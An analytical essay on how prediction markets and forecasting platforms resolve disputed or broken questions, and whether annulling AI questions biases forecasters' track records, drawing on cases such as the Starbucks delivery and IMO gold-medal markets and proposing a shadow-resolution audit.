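Prediction market traders use the word "rulescuck" for someone who makes a farsighted bet and loses it on a technicality. The blogger Scott Alexander collected several alleged cases in a January 2026 survey, *Mantic Monday*, including a Polymarket contract on whether the United States would invade Venezuela. On January 3, American forces bombed the country and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Polymarket resolved the contract No because the rules defined an invasion as an offensive intended to establish control over some of Venezuela's territory.

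The survey also describes the dispute over Kalshi's 2025 Oscars market. Under Kalshi's rules, the market would settle when a major news source published the audience figures. The *New York Times* printed a number minutes after the ceremony, without calling it preliminary, and reported a higher one the next day. Kalshi used the first number, so traders who had correctly predicted the final audience lost.

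Defenders of strictness reply that these traders could have read the rules before betting. This is fairly convincing for Venezuela, where the definition was part of the contract. It is weaker for the Oscars, because even a careful reader might assume that a published audience figure would be the final one. Alexander considers one dispute in the survey an outright failure and the rest honest cases of ambiguous rules. The disputes are also a small share of all markets, since Polymarket resolves about a thousand a month and Kalshi closer to five thousand.

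The number of complaints doesn't show that strict resolutions are unfair, either. *Mantic Monday* quotes a market observer named Cole, who calls losing traders "huge whiners" and thinks they complain more when their bets are small and frivolous.

A requirement that looks like a technicality can matter. Kalshi had a market on whether the government would forgive student loan debt, and its rules required a law or an executive order. In August 2022 the Biden administration announced broad debt relief without either. Traders who had correctly expected the announcement lost money, and the wording seemed clearly at fault. But courts blocked the plan before it canceled any debt, and the Supreme Court struck it down in 2023.

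Written rules don't always give forecasters enough information. Prieto (2023) analyzed AI forecasts that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy had commissioned from Metaculus. One question asked for the best result by January 2022 on WikiText-103, a test of how well models predict text. Its fine print excluded some models because of how their developers had trained them, but a popular public leaderboard included them, so forecasters struggled to find reliable figures. The crowd's median forecast was 15.71, and the final result was 14.80 (lower is better). The confusion may have contributed to the miss, although the crowd also underestimated progress on several other AI benchmarks.

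Traders who understand the rules can also lose because the source named in the rules is wrong. A Polymarket contract on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad relied on maps from the Institute for the Study of War. The price had fallen toward zero. A few hours before the market resolved, the map changed to show a Russian capture that had not happened, and Polymarket resolved the market Yes. The Institute later called the change unapproved and fired a staff member. A reasonable forecast of 1% would have received a Brier score of 0.98.

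The reply also depends on the platform applying its own rules. *Mantic Monday* describes one outright failure, a Polymarket contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal. In March 2025, holders of Yes pushed for a resolution while no Polymarket employees were working. With two minutes of voting left, an employee said the answer should be No. Voters had no time to switch, so Polymarket changed its own recommendation to Yes, which won with 99% of the vote.

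Traders who took the rules of Polymarket's market on the 2024 Venezuelan presidential election at face value lost money. The rules named official information from Venezuela as the primary source, but also mentioned a consensus of credible reporting. The government declared Maduro the winner, while the opposition published more credible figures showing that its candidate, Edmundo González, had won. Metaculus resolved its question for Maduro. On Polymarket, Maduro still traded at only 75% on August 2, which suggests that traders doubted whether the official result would decide the market. Four days later, with more than $6 million in bets, the market resolved for González, and Maduro shares bought at 75 cents became worthless.

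## The case for following the question's intent or giving partial credit

If Metaculus annuls the CodeTest question, its readers learn nothing about whether a model reached 90%, and a strict No would mislead them. The researcher David Manheim argues in *Systematizing Epistemics* that a question's intent should help settle it, within limits. On that view, administrators can usually save a broken question using one of several tools.

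### When intent should decide

Manheim begins by comparing forecasting platforms to accounting. In a rule-based system, regulators try to cover every eventuality, so clever accountants look for loopholes and regulators keep adding rules to close them. A system based on principles has perhaps a dozen guidelines, such as consistency and good faith, and accountants get in trouble for breaking their spirit. Real systems mix the two. Manheim thinks forecasting platforms have put most of their effort into rules and left the principles unstated.

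He accepts that rules have advantages. They make decisions easier to predict and help when people don't trust whoever makes them. A camera can enforce a speed limit, but somebody has to judge whether driving was "unsafe". Without rules, a pundit who predicts "increased Chinese aggression" can claim success whatever China does, which is much harder after predicting a death in a confrontation in the South China Sea.

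Forecasters usually want clear rules, while readers and sponsors want an answer to the question they had in mind. A question meant to track COVID-19 cases in early 2020 could end up measuring how quickly governments rolled out tests, which is little use to a hospital planning for patients.

A commenter on the essay suggested that Manheim's view amounts to putting the spirit of a question above its letter. Manheim agreed in general but called that claim underspecified. He argued more narrowly that intent should decide between the possible readings when the wording seems ambiguous, but shouldn't change the resolution when the wording is clear.

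Manheim's example of clear but unhelpful wording is a question on whether Democrats will pass H.R.2280, a gun bill, with 51 votes in the Senate. If Congress enacted the same measures through another bill, the question would still resolve No. He would rather ask whether Congress will enact "a bill such as H.R.2280", though he admits that this is harder to resolve. But once the narrow question is open, his rule requires administrators to follow its wording.

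Metaculus did much the same with a question about whether Democrats would have a majority in the US Senate. The criteria required at least 51 seats. Democrats had 50 seats and controlled the chamber through the vice president's tie-breaking vote, which many people would call a majority, but the administrators kept to the 51-seat requirement.

CodeTest is harder to classify. Its criteria name the official leaderboard, which seems clear enough for the question to resolve No. Yet *Systematizing Epistemics* includes a very similar case, in which a question names a source that has shut down and recommended a replacement. Manheim thinks that in that case, forecasting what happened in the world should take priority over forecasting what one source reports. The two positions are consistent only if losing the source makes the wording unclear. That is a reasonable reading, since the CodeTest criteria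 don't cover what to do without a leaderboard, but a strict administrator would answer that there can be no qualifying score without one.

So the dispute shifts from the question's intent to the clarity of its wording. The same commenter objected that wording can be clear to some people but not others, and doubted that a flexible approach could work beyond a small group of like-minded forecasters. They also thought the harm from unpredictable resolutions probably outweighs the benefit of more sensible ones. Manheim granted that it sometimes does, and he makes a similar point in his essay, where he argues that social norms work badly in large groups of strangers.

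### Clarifying a question while it is open

Administrators can apply a question's intent most fairly before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose that when the CodeTest leaderboard closes in June, Metaculus announces that any score reproduced by outside researchers will count. No model has reached 90% yet, so the announcement doesn't help anyone whose forecast has already proved wrong, and everyone can still update their forecasts.

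Metaculus decides whether to clarify a question mainly based on what is fair to people who have already forecast, which favors early clarifications and ones that barely change the meaning. Under its question-writing guidelines, administrators typically use the question's text and comments to record any change.

Polymarket gives itself more freedom. According to the Polymarket Guide's *Market Clarifications*, it can clarify a market at any point before resolution, even after a dispute has begun. It generally cancels outstanding orders before a clarification that traders are expecting, if nobody has proposed an outcome yet. This protects traders with open orders at the old price, but not those who have already traded. A clarification may also apply to other markets with similar wording, whose traders may not have been paying attention.

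Most of these clarifications come fairly early in the settlement process. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, linked Polymarket clarifications to the technical requests that UMA uses to settle markets. In 1,426 of the 1,711 links (83%), the clarification came after the request was created but before anyone had proposed an outcome. But the event may already have happened by then, and many people may have traded.

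Clarifications don't always follow the question's intent. The Polymarket Guide describes a market on whether Ghislaine Maxwell, the convicted associate of Jeffrey Epstein, would testify before Congress in 2025. A House committee subpoenaed her for an interview in prison, and the price went to around 50 cents because traders disagreed about whether that would count. Polymarket's clarification deliberately left the matter open. The guide adds that Polymarket sometimes narrows a market's scope just enough to keep people trading, and that it may treat an uncertain price as a sign that traders don't agree on a broad reading. This is circular, because the price itself depends on how traders read the question. Some traders also request clarifications to raise the value of their positions.

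Even a well-meant clarification can make early forecasts misleading. Suppose that in January a group of forecasters thinks there is a 70% chance that a model will reach 90% on CodeTest during the year. They also know that the maintainers check submissions slowly, and think a successful model has only a 30% chance of appearing on the leaderboard before the deadline. They therefore forecast 0.70 × 0.30 = 21%. After the leaderboard closes, Metaculus clarifies that a reproduced score is enough, and the question resolves Yes. Here is how their January forecast scores, next to the forecast they would have given if the criteria had allowed reproduced scores from the start:

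- January forecast of 21%: (0.21 − 1)² ≈ 0.62
- Forecast of 70% on the clarified question: (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09

This group thought the advance was likely but doubted that the paperwork requirements would be met, so somebody studying how well people predicted AI progress a year ahead would wrongly conclude that they badly underestimated it. They can improve their overall scores by raising their forecasts after the clarification, but a reader interested in long-range prediction cares about the January forecast.

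A clarified question is harder to spot in the record than an annulled one, which leaves a visible gap. Because the clarified question resolves Yes or No like any other, an analyst has to read its page to discover that the early and late forecasters were answering different questions. The analyst could then score only the forecasts made after the change, but that would discard the longest-range ones.

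Not every clarification causes this problem. If nearly everyone had assumed that a reproduced score would count, the January forecasts would still measure what they appear to measure. One rough test is how much the crowd forecast moved on the day of the clarification. A jump from 21% to 70% with no news about AI would suggest that the question had changed for most forecasters, while little movement would suggest that it hadn't.

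### Replacing a source that has disappeared

Replacing a source can be less disruptive, because forecasters can know in advance that it might happen. Metaculus distinguishes between questions about what a source does and questions that use a source to measure something else. A question about how many votes a candidate will receive in the Electoral College is about that body's actions, so no other source can replace it. A question about COVID-19 deaths "according to the CDC" may be about the deaths themselves, with the US health agency's count as an acceptable approximation.

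By default, Metaculus looks for a functional equivalent, and this policy applies to CodeTest because the question's author did not opt out. The author could have done so by writing that the question would resolve Ambiguous if the leaderboard disappeared, or that it tracked the leaderboard's listings regardless of what others published.

Which results count as equivalent to the leaderboard's is less clear. If a university runs the same problems under the same rules, its results should count. Scores from a new edition, CodeTest 2, probably would not, because 90% on harder problems is a different achievement. A company's own announcement could also mislead, since a model that solves 84% of the problems on its first attempt might solve 93% with five attempts at each, which the official leaderboard may have banned.

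Manheim suggests that question writers ask for "the best published estimate" of a quantity instead of the number from one named source. Someone may have to decide which estimate is best, but the question will remain usable if a source closes or a better one appears.

He also warns that some fallback rules make questions worse, such as using the last value a source published before it closed. If the top CodeTest score was 84% in June, this rule would resolve the question No six months early, whatever AI models did afterward. The wording would be clear, but forecasters would have to estimate how long a website would stay online. The standard advice to name a fallback is therefore incomplete, because the fallback must also preserve what people wanted to know.

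### Asking a named panel

Sometimes no source can settle a question, and somebody has to use their judgment. Metaculus reserves its Resolution Councils for questions it thinks could be in the site's top 1% by impact. The resolution criteria name the council's members, who choose the resolution that best fits the question and its criteria. If a member is unavailable, Metaculus may appoint a replacement.

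A panel can also protect against bias. Under the rules of the forecasting contest that included the Senate question, the organizers would consult at least three independent people about ambiguous cases, none of whom knew the organizers' hypotheses or who was taking part. This didn't change the resolution in that case, but judges who don't know who stands to gain are harder to accuse of favoritism.

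AI questions seem especially suited to panels. *Long list of AI questions*, a collection on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes many that rely on a "resolution council" because they would be hard to resolve otherwise. Experts could, for instance, judge whether the technology of a given year was good enough to build a superhuman player of some board game, even if nobody had built one. This approach requires a council that is willing to do the work.

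Panels also add a forecast of the judges to the forecast of the event. Suppose Ana thinks that a panel will rule Yes 90% of the time if an advance has happened and 20% of the time if it hasn't. If she wants a good score, she should forecast the chance of a Yes ruling:

- She gives the advance a 70% chance: 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 69%
- She gives the advance a 10% chance: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 27%

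The judges' mistakes barely change her forecast in the first case, because wrong Yes rulings and wrong No rulings roughly cancel out. In the second case, they nearly triple it. Panels are therefore riskiest for questions about unlikely events, including sudden leaps in AI, because most of the Yes rulings on those questions could be mistakes.

Readers can't easily undo this calculation. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) points out that in markets where token holders settle disputes, the displayed price combines beliefs about the event with expectations about the ruling, and a casual reader sees only one number.

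UMA's voters also have a financial reason to consider how others will vote. *Mantic Monday* explains that voters on the losing side forfeit some of their stake to the winners, so everyone tries to vote with the majority. This works when the truth is the obvious answer to agree on. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026) treats ambiguous markets as a separate problem, because if a market has no single correct outcome, it isn't clear what error voters are being punished for.

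The best-known example is a set of Polymarket contracts on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. Traders bet over $100 million on them. The rules for one market didn't define "suit", though the Polymarket Guide reports that early discussions had generally settled on a Western-style suit. Zelensky then appeared in outfits that some news organizations called suits and others didn't. A menswear commentator thought one outfit met the technical definition but most people wouldn't consider it a suit. According to *Mantic Monday*, the voters switched sides several times before settling on No.

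Under Manheim's rule, the voters would follow the question's intent, but the rule doesn't settle whose intent counts. On Manifold, it is normally the creator's. According to its moderator guide, moderators should first try to reach the creator when criteria are unclear, and may wait a couple of months if the alternative is an N/A. If the creator never replies, three moderators have to agree on an interpretation, or the market resolves N/A. In another comment on *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, Eliza wondered whether moderators resolving a market that depends on the creator's opinion should give their own view or guess what the creator would have thought. Dreev was happy for the moderators' judgment to replace the creator's, as long as traders know this could happen.

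### Resolving to a probability

A panel still has to choose between Yes and No, even if the truth seems to lie in between. Manifold allows questions to resolve to a probability such as 75%, which avoids that choice. Dreev considers such a resolution very fair if the number best describes what happened.

Under the rules in *Market details*, an older page of Manifold documentation, the percentage a market resolves to determines its payouts. At 30%, 100 Yes shares pay 30 mana and 100 No shares pay 70. If the market resolves to 75%, a trader who bought 100 Yes shares at 60% makes 15 mana, and one who bought them at 90% loses 15.

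Manifold's *FAQ* generally recommends choosing Yes or No, and allows a partial resolution only with a good justification. Binary questions on Metaculus can resolve only as Yes, No, Ambiguous or Annulled, so giving partial credit on a flawed question there would require a change of policy.

An analyst can still compute a Brier score for a partial resolution by using 0.75 as the outcome. The last column of this table gives an alternative, which adds three-quarters of the Yes score to one-quarter of the No score:

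| Forecast | Outcome of 0.75 | If Yes | If No | Weighted average of Yes and No scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.0225 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| 75% | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0.1875 |
| 90% | 0.0225 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.21 |

Scoring against 0.75 rewards forecasters for getting close to the administrator's number. A 75% forecast gets a perfect score, which would require complete certainty on an ordinary question. The 60% and 90% forecasts tie, although the 90% forecast would have scored far better if the question had resolved Yes.

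Forecasters should therefore report the average resolution they expect. Say Ana gives a 40% chance to a clear success, 40% to a clear failure, and 20% to a muddled result that would count as 75% Yes. Her best forecast is 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 55%. A reader could easily conclude that she thinks success is more likely than not, though she gives a clear success only 40%.

Partial resolutions also make scores look better. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 on every ordinary question but (0.50 − 0.75)² = 0.0625 on one resolved at 0.75. The weighted average corrects for this by adding 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 to everybody's score, which returns that person to 0.25 and leaves the ranking on the question unchanged. An analyst who mixes partial and ordinary resolutions should use the weighted version, because otherwise forecasters who happened to answer more partially resolved questions will appear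 more accurate.

The case for partial credit also depends on what the 75% means. If three of four countries sign a treaty, that might reasonably count as three-quarters of a Yes, but partial credit makes less sense for a 93% score on CodeTest, which isn't three-quarters of a pass. Administrators could instead use 75% as their estimate of the chance that the maintainers would have accepted the score. Dreev similarly recommends that a market that depends on the opinion of a creator who has disappeared resolve to the estimated chance that the creator would have said Yes.

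If that estimate comes from the market price, traders can manipulate it. When a creator promises to resolve to the final price, someone with enough money can buy No shares until Yes falls to 1%, hold it there, and collect the payout. Dreev suggests using the price from before anyone knew the creator was gone, or letting a panel of moderators depart from the price when another number seems fairer. Eliza points out that using the price would fail if traders anticipated it early on.

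Resolving to the market price also distorts track records, even if nobody manipulates the price. If the crowd forecasts 75% and the question resolves to 75%, the crowd gets a perfect Brier score of zero, however wrong it was about the event.

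## Whether broken AI questions are a random sample

If broken AI questions are a random sample of all AI questions, leaving them out shortens a track record but doesn't bias it. If they are mostly questions on which AI did well in a way the wording didn't allow for, leaving them out understates how fast AI has progressed and makes forecasters who missed that progress look more accurate than they were.

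In a 2024 LessWrong discussion about ambiguous prediction markets, one participant took the first view. They thought ambiguous markets resolve fairly randomly, so the surprises should mostly cancel for somebody with many small positions. Someone replied with the example of a security that has a 95% chance of tracking Google's share price and a 5% chance of tracking the number of hairs on its chief executive's head. Gains and losses might even out, but when the security's price fell, nobody would know whether Google was in trouble or its chief executive was losing hair.

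Even if the first participant is right about traders, a fair track record requires a stricter kind of randomness. A trader can hold Yes in some markets and No in others, so their luck could even out even if every broken question had been heading for Yes. A track record stays fair only if, among questions with the same forecast, annulment is equally likely whether or not the event happened. Suppose 100 AI questions are forecast at 30%, and 30 of the events happen. If administrators annul ten questions at random, they will remove about three questions whose events happened and seven whose events didn't. If they instead remove eight whose events happened and two whose events didn't, the annulment is outcome-dependent.

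The second view is that AI questions are more likely to break when AI does well. Question writers describe a capability in the form they expect it to take, such as a leaderboard score, a journal paper or a public release. If AI makes little progress, no model comes near the threshold, and the question resolves No without any dispute over its wording. If AI does well, it may do so in a form the wording doesn't cover. Annulling these questions would remove near-successes from the record.

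There is also reason to expect the opposite tilt, toward questions that would have resolved No. Yes can be much easier to establish than No, as with the question about prediction market losses, so an administrator who demands proof will mostly annul when the event didn't happen. Forecasters can also lose interest in a benchmark because models keep failing at it, and then nobody publishes the score that would settle the question.

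Any count of broken questions has to be compared with a base rate. Metaculus reports that about 70% of the questions on its main feed resolve No. If AI questions are similar, a random sample of broken ones would also lean No by more than two to one. Even an even split between Yes and No would therefore be some evidence that questions leaning Yes break more often.

### How often questions break

The 8% annulment rate for Metaculus comes from a study by the forecasting company FutureSearch, *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026). The study describes it as Metaculus' historical rate but doesn't explain how annulments were counted. The rate isn't specific to AI questions, and it could include automatic annulments of conditional questions or older questions that Metaculus labeled Ambiguous.

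Their own data are better documented. They had AI agents write 1,499 questions, mostly from news articles, that would resolve in the last eleven weeks of 2025. An expert then carefully resolved a random 100 of them and decided that three needed annulment. In one case, a US government shutdown had stopped data collection. In the other two, the allowed sources had never published the figure. None of the three involved an event happening in an unexpected form. But AI is not among the 12 topics into which the researchers sorted their questions, so these cases provide little evidence about the second view.

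From three cases in 100, they estimate a rate of (3 + 1) / (100 + 2) = 3.9%, using a standard method that assumes nothing in advance about the rate. The 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, which only just includes the Metaculus figure. The comparison may also make the AI-written questions look better than they are, since all of them resolved within three months, while many Metaculus questions stay open for years, which gives their assumptions more time to fail. Metaculus' own short questions break at a similar rate. In the second quarter of 2025, it gave its professional forecasters 100 questions that resolved within the quarter, and annulled four of them.

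The annulment rate also depends on what resolves the questions. Bosse and colleagues used three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 to settle disagreements. The Gemini agents alone would have annulled none of the 1,499 questions, and the full system annulled five. If the expert's 3% held for the whole set, about 45 should have been annulled.

For example, one question was whether the US Department of Transportation would list certain road safety grants on its website during a set period. Depending on its instructions, Opus 4.5 either recognized that it couldn't check or found archived copies of the page. Gemini resolved the question from the current page because the "last updated" date fell in the right period. A benchmark that relies on a resolver like this would have almost no annulled questions, but some of its Yes and No answers would be unfounded.

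The only figures specific to AI are guesses. In the LessWrong discussion, the AI researcher Jacob Pfau estimated that 33% of AI questions on Metaculus and 66% on Manifold had significant ambiguity, meaning ambiguity that shifted Pfau's forecast by more than 10%. By comparison, under 5% of Polymarket's markets were contentious. Pfau's figures aren't annulment rates, and Pfau didn't describe a sample. One complaint was that most questions about AI benchmarks don't say whether a model may search the web or take a majority vote over many attempts.

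A third of questions could be ambiguous while only 8% are annulled, because most ambiguities never come up. Suppose the CodeTest question, with its 90% threshold, doesn't say whether majority voting is allowed:

| Score on one attempt | Score with majority voting | Does the ambiguity matter? |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | No, the model fails either way |
| 84% | 93% | Yes |
| 94% | 97% | No, the model passes either way |

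The ambiguity matters only if the best model is close to the threshold, so benchmark questions that break this way are not typical. AI nearly reached the target in all of them, but that doesn't show how they should have resolved. In the middle row, a reader who cares what a model can do in practice might say Yes, and one who wants a fair comparison with people who had one attempt might say No.

### The Starbucks question

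The best-known annulled AI question was part of the 2025 forecasting contest run by Metaculus and Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. Metaculus' *Will US residents be able to order Starbucks delivery* (2025) asked whether they could do so "using one of these major AI interfaces before 2026". It opened on January 10, 2025, and was due to close on December 31. It drew 1,298 forecasters, and Metaculus gave a crowd forecast of 75.1% and a middle range of 60% to 90%. Metaculus annulled the question on January 30, after 20 days.

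A week before that, on January 23, OpenAI had released Operator, an agent that could use a web browser to carry out tasks such as ordering food. At first, only US subscribers to OpenAI's most expensive plan could use it. The question's summary gives the result as Annulled, without a reason. The timing suggests that the capability arrived sooner than the question's author expected, but it doesn't establish that this is why the question was annulled.

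Other explanations are plausible. Someone may have found that one of the listed interfaces could already place such an order before the question opened. The list of interfaces may also have been unclear for reasons unrelated to Operator. If the contest's organizers had doubts about the wording, they had a reason to act quickly, because Metaculus had set January 31 as the deadline for contest forecasts, and the question was to be scored on the forecasts standing on February 1.

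If the question was annulled because Operator had arguably met the criteria, the annulment removed a likely Yes, on which the crowd would have had a good Brier score of about 0.06. If it was annulled because the list was faulty, the annulment is not evidence of whether the event would have happened.

The dates make it unlikely that anyone found fault with the wording to escape a bad score, because most of the year was still to come and contestants could still change their forecasts. Questions annulled after their deadline could have this bias.

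The Starbucks question is now missing from the contest's record. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest* reports 33 questions in the 2025 contest. A participant's review, Entropic Thoughts' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective*, counts 32 yes-or-no questions with a definite outcome and gives the crowd a Brier score of 0.17 on them. If only the Starbucks question dropped out, that would explain the difference, and the contest would have lost 3% of its questions, about the same share as the two samples of short questions above.

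### The Olympiad gold medals

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a better test, because several platforms asked almost the same question about it and there is little doubt about what happened. In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, which Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) describes as just enough for gold. In an announcement quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, OpenAI reported a score of 35 out of 42 and said it didn't plan to release anything with this level of mathematical ability for several months.

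Traders had put about $1 million into a Polymarket market on whether any AI would win IMO gold by the end of 2025. For a Yes, the rules required either the IMO Grand Challenge or the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad to show that an AI had won its challenge or prize. The last trades priced No at 99.9 cents, although the market's title suggests Yes. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* had a similar rule, under which the Grand Challenge's committee and the trading firm XTX Markets would verify the outcome.

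Well before the contest, a trader commenting on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* observed that real-money markets stood at about 30% while Manifold was at 70%. Another guessed that the real-money markets required an open-source model. If that was the reason, most of the gap had nothing to do with how good AI was at mathematics.

Polymarket used the same two sources for its 2026 market. In June 2026, traders were paying about 82 cents for Yes. In July, systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu achieved perfect scores on that year's IMO problems. An unofficial copy of Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* from August shows Yes at 15% to 22%, and its commentary attributes the low price to doubts about whether the results satisfied the rules. Traders had bet only about $10,000, so the price is weak evidence. Still, it seems to have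 fallen sharply after AI did what the market's title describes.

These markets support the idea that AI often succeeds in a form the rules don't cover, but they stayed in the record. An analyst who uses the 2025 Polymarket market will count it as a No, and a count of annulments would leave it out. Platforms that apply their rules strictly resolve such near-successes as No.

The Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* avoided the problem, partly because Yudkowsky, whose bet with Christiano inspired the market, had foreseen it. Christiano gave an AI gold medal by 2025 a chance of 8%, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. In an exchange that the market reproduces, Yudkowsky noticed that the Grand Challenge required an AI to be open source before the contest. He called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could make a prediction count as false even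 though the technical capability existed. The market left the requirement out and would resolve Yes if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded.

It was still unclear which AI systems were eligible. When traders asked whether a new model could qualify on the 2024 problems, Christiano said in the comments on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that only the 2025 contest would count by then. Christiano later posted a much longer clarification. For instance, the AI had to work within the contest's time limit of 4.5 hours a day, and its makers couldn't adjust it after seeing the problems. If it was unclear how the official judges would have graded the answers, Christiano would resolve the question to a personal estimate of the chance that the answers deserved gold.

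The clarification also shows how much the forecast depended on the interpretation of the question. Christiano would have raised the 8% forecast to 10% if AI companies had until the end of 2025 to attempt that year's problems, and far higher if they could have attempted any past Olympiad at any time. These three predictions would be indistinguishable in an archive that recorded only the market's title.

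Another Manifold market, *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), suggests the opposite. It was about whether a model already available to the public could win gold. After the contest, a trader found a paper that seemed to show one doing so. The creator replied that the researchers had given the model hints and sampled one solution 20 times. The market was meant to test whether a model could solve the problems without any information about their solutions. When the research group MathArena tested public models independently, none came close to gold.

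The creator resolved the market No on July 29. They also offered to pay Yes bettors double their lost winnings, on the condition that the same prompting method achieved gold or near-gold on the 2026 problems. The question's literal wording could have supported Yes, but its intent favored No, so anyone who assumes that intent always favors the AI would have counted this question wrongly.

### Other ways AI questions break or survive

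AI sometimes reaches a milestone earlier than forecasters expect without making the question impossible to resolve. Metaculus user qumeric (2022) asked when an AI would win a gold medal in the International Olympiad in Informatics. The crowd forecast November 28, 2025, but Metaculus resolved the question to February 3, 2025, almost ten months earlier. Because the question resolved, the crowd's error counts in its track record.

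A narrow condition can also keep a question open instead of breaking it. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) was reasonably still open in the autumn of 2025, with an estimate of August 2026, because the models that had reached gold that summer were not open source. Such a question stays out of the track record while it is open, and its absence won't show up in a study of annulments alone.

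Some annulments have no connection with AI capabilities and don't suggest that AI did better than expected. Metaculus annulled a question about how many OpenAI executives or board members would step down before the "next meeting (10/10)". Its forecasting range, as well as its wording, seems to have been faulty, because the crowd put 41% of its probability on fewer than zero departures. The question about whether the US government would find that a very large AI model had been trained probably failed because the president changed.

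A benchmark can break a question by understating or overstating AI's ability. The Manifold market *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* relied on a test of how well AI can operate a computer. According to a comment on Manifold, OpenAI reported 42.9% for a new version of Operator but thought that faults in the automatic grader had made this score much too low. The market's rules guard against inflated scores. They exclude results based on the best of several attempts, because the people the model was compared with had only one, and they allow the creator to reduce or disqualify scores if the test problems were in the training data.

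OSWorld's maintainers then revised the benchmark, and a trader worried that nobody would run the old version again. The trader noted that people still ran the original SWE-bench, a test of programming ability, after a revised version appeared, but that it had been far more popular than OSWorld to begin with. A question may therefore break because its author picked an obscure benchmark, regardless of what AI can do.

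The table lists eight of these AI questions. The Facebook question about explaining recommendations and the question about a model with 100 trillion parameters also appeared earlier.

| Question | What broke | Which way the intent pointed | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starbucks delivery through an AI interface | Reason unclear | Unclear | Annulled |
| Government finding on a very large model | Probably a policy change | Unclear | Annulled |
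| OpenAI executives stepping down | Loose wording, faulty range | Neither way, as the answer is a number | Annulled |
| Facebook explaining its recommendations | The feature already existed | Yes | Ambiguous |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 (Polymarket) | Only two named bodies could confirm a win | Yes | No at 99.9 cents in the last trades |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 (Christiano and Yudkowsky) | Unclear which contests and systems counted | Yes | Clarified before the contest |
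| Olympiad gold by a publicly accessible model | Researchers gave a model hints | No | No |
| Model with 100 trillion parameters | The title allowed sparse models | Arguably No | Yes |

Only the first four questions dropped out of the record. Of these, only the Facebook question clearly leaned Yes. It broke because the event had already happened when the question opened, and a flaw of that kind always removes a Yes. The Starbucks question might be another example. The clearest cases of AI succeeding in an unexpected form are the Olympiad markets, which stayed in the record.

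So the table supports the second view less than the Olympiad stories alone would suggest, but it doesn't establish the first view either. Eight cases are too few, and three of them concern the same contest, so those three are closer to one piece of evidence than three. All eight are also cases that somebody found interesting enough to discuss, and people are more likely to remember the market where an AI's gold medal didn't count than the one about OpenAI's board.

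### An audit that could settle it

A researcher could test the two views by giving every excluded AI question a shadow resolution, an unofficial Yes or No that doesn't affect anyone's score, and comparing the results with the forecasts.

The first step would be to list every AI question that a platform annulled, labeled Ambiguous or resolved N/A. The researcher should define "AI question" before looking at any outcomes, or they could easily include the Facebook question because it fits a theory. They would also have to remove conditional questions whose condition wasn't met. A second list should cover AI questions that a platform clarified or resolved against their apparent intent, because the first list would miss the Olympiad markets.

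Several raters would then judge each question independently. They would see the question's original wording and a summary of what had happened by the original deadline. For the Starbucks question, the summary would cover all of 2025, not just the 20 days before Metaculus annulled it. The raters will inevitably know some of the history of AI, but they shouldn't see the forecasts, the comments or the platform's decision, so that they don't know which answer would make the crowd look wrong. Mixing in questions that resolved normally would help to hide which ones the platform had excluded, and would show how often the raters agree with official resolutions.

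Each rater would answer each question twice, once by its literal wording and once by its intent, and could mark either answer as undetermined. If AI capabilities tend to arrive in forms that question writers didn't foresee, many excluded questions should be Yes by intent but No or undetermined by wording. If questions usually break because a website closed or a policy changed, this pattern should not appear.

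Some intended questions have no answer because nobody ran the relevant test. A rule from Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* could help with these. If no suitable evidence appears, the market resolves to its creator's estimate of the probability that an existing AI could do this, given four months of one engineer's time. Raters could give similar probabilities, though these would be weaker evidence than a Yes or No.

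The researcher would compare the shadow resolutions with forecasts made a fixed time after each question opened, such as seven days. The final forecast is a poor choice because by then people may be predicting the annulment itself. Thirty days would be too long because it would leave out the Starbucks question.

Suppose a platform has 750 AI questions and has excluded 60 (8%) of them. The average forecast on the excluded questions is 35%. If the crowd is well calibrated and the exclusions are random, about 0.35 × 60 = 21 should turn out Yes. The standard deviation is √(60 × 0.35 × 0.65) ≈ 3.7, so anything from 14 to 28 would be unsurprising. If the raters found 36, that would look like strong evidence of missing near-successes. If they found eight, that would suggest the exclusions mostly removed non-events.

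But the crowd might underestimate AI on every kind of question, so the researcher should check the 690 questions that resolved normally. If their average forecast was also 35% but 45% of them resolved Yes, then some of the surplus among the excluded questions is unrelated to annulment. The researcher should then compare the excluded questions' Yes rate of 60% (36 out of 60) with 45%, rather than with the 35% forecast. The standard error of that 15-point gap is √(0.60 × 0.40 / 60 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 690) ≈ 6.6 points, so the gap is about 2.3 standard errors. That is decent evidence of a real difference, but much weaker than in the first calculation.

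It would be weaker still if the questions were related. A single breakthrough can decide a dozen AI questions, and closing one leaderboard can break several. The researcher would need to group related questions and treat each group as closer to a single observation. Pooling several platforms would add questions, but many would be about the same events.

Undetermined questions also need care, because dropping them would repeat the original problem on a smaller scale. Suppose the raters judge 36 questions Yes and 14 No, and can't decide 10. Counting all ten as No gives 60% Yes, and counting all ten as Yes gives 77%. The conclusion is the same either way here, but it might well not be with 30 undecided questions.

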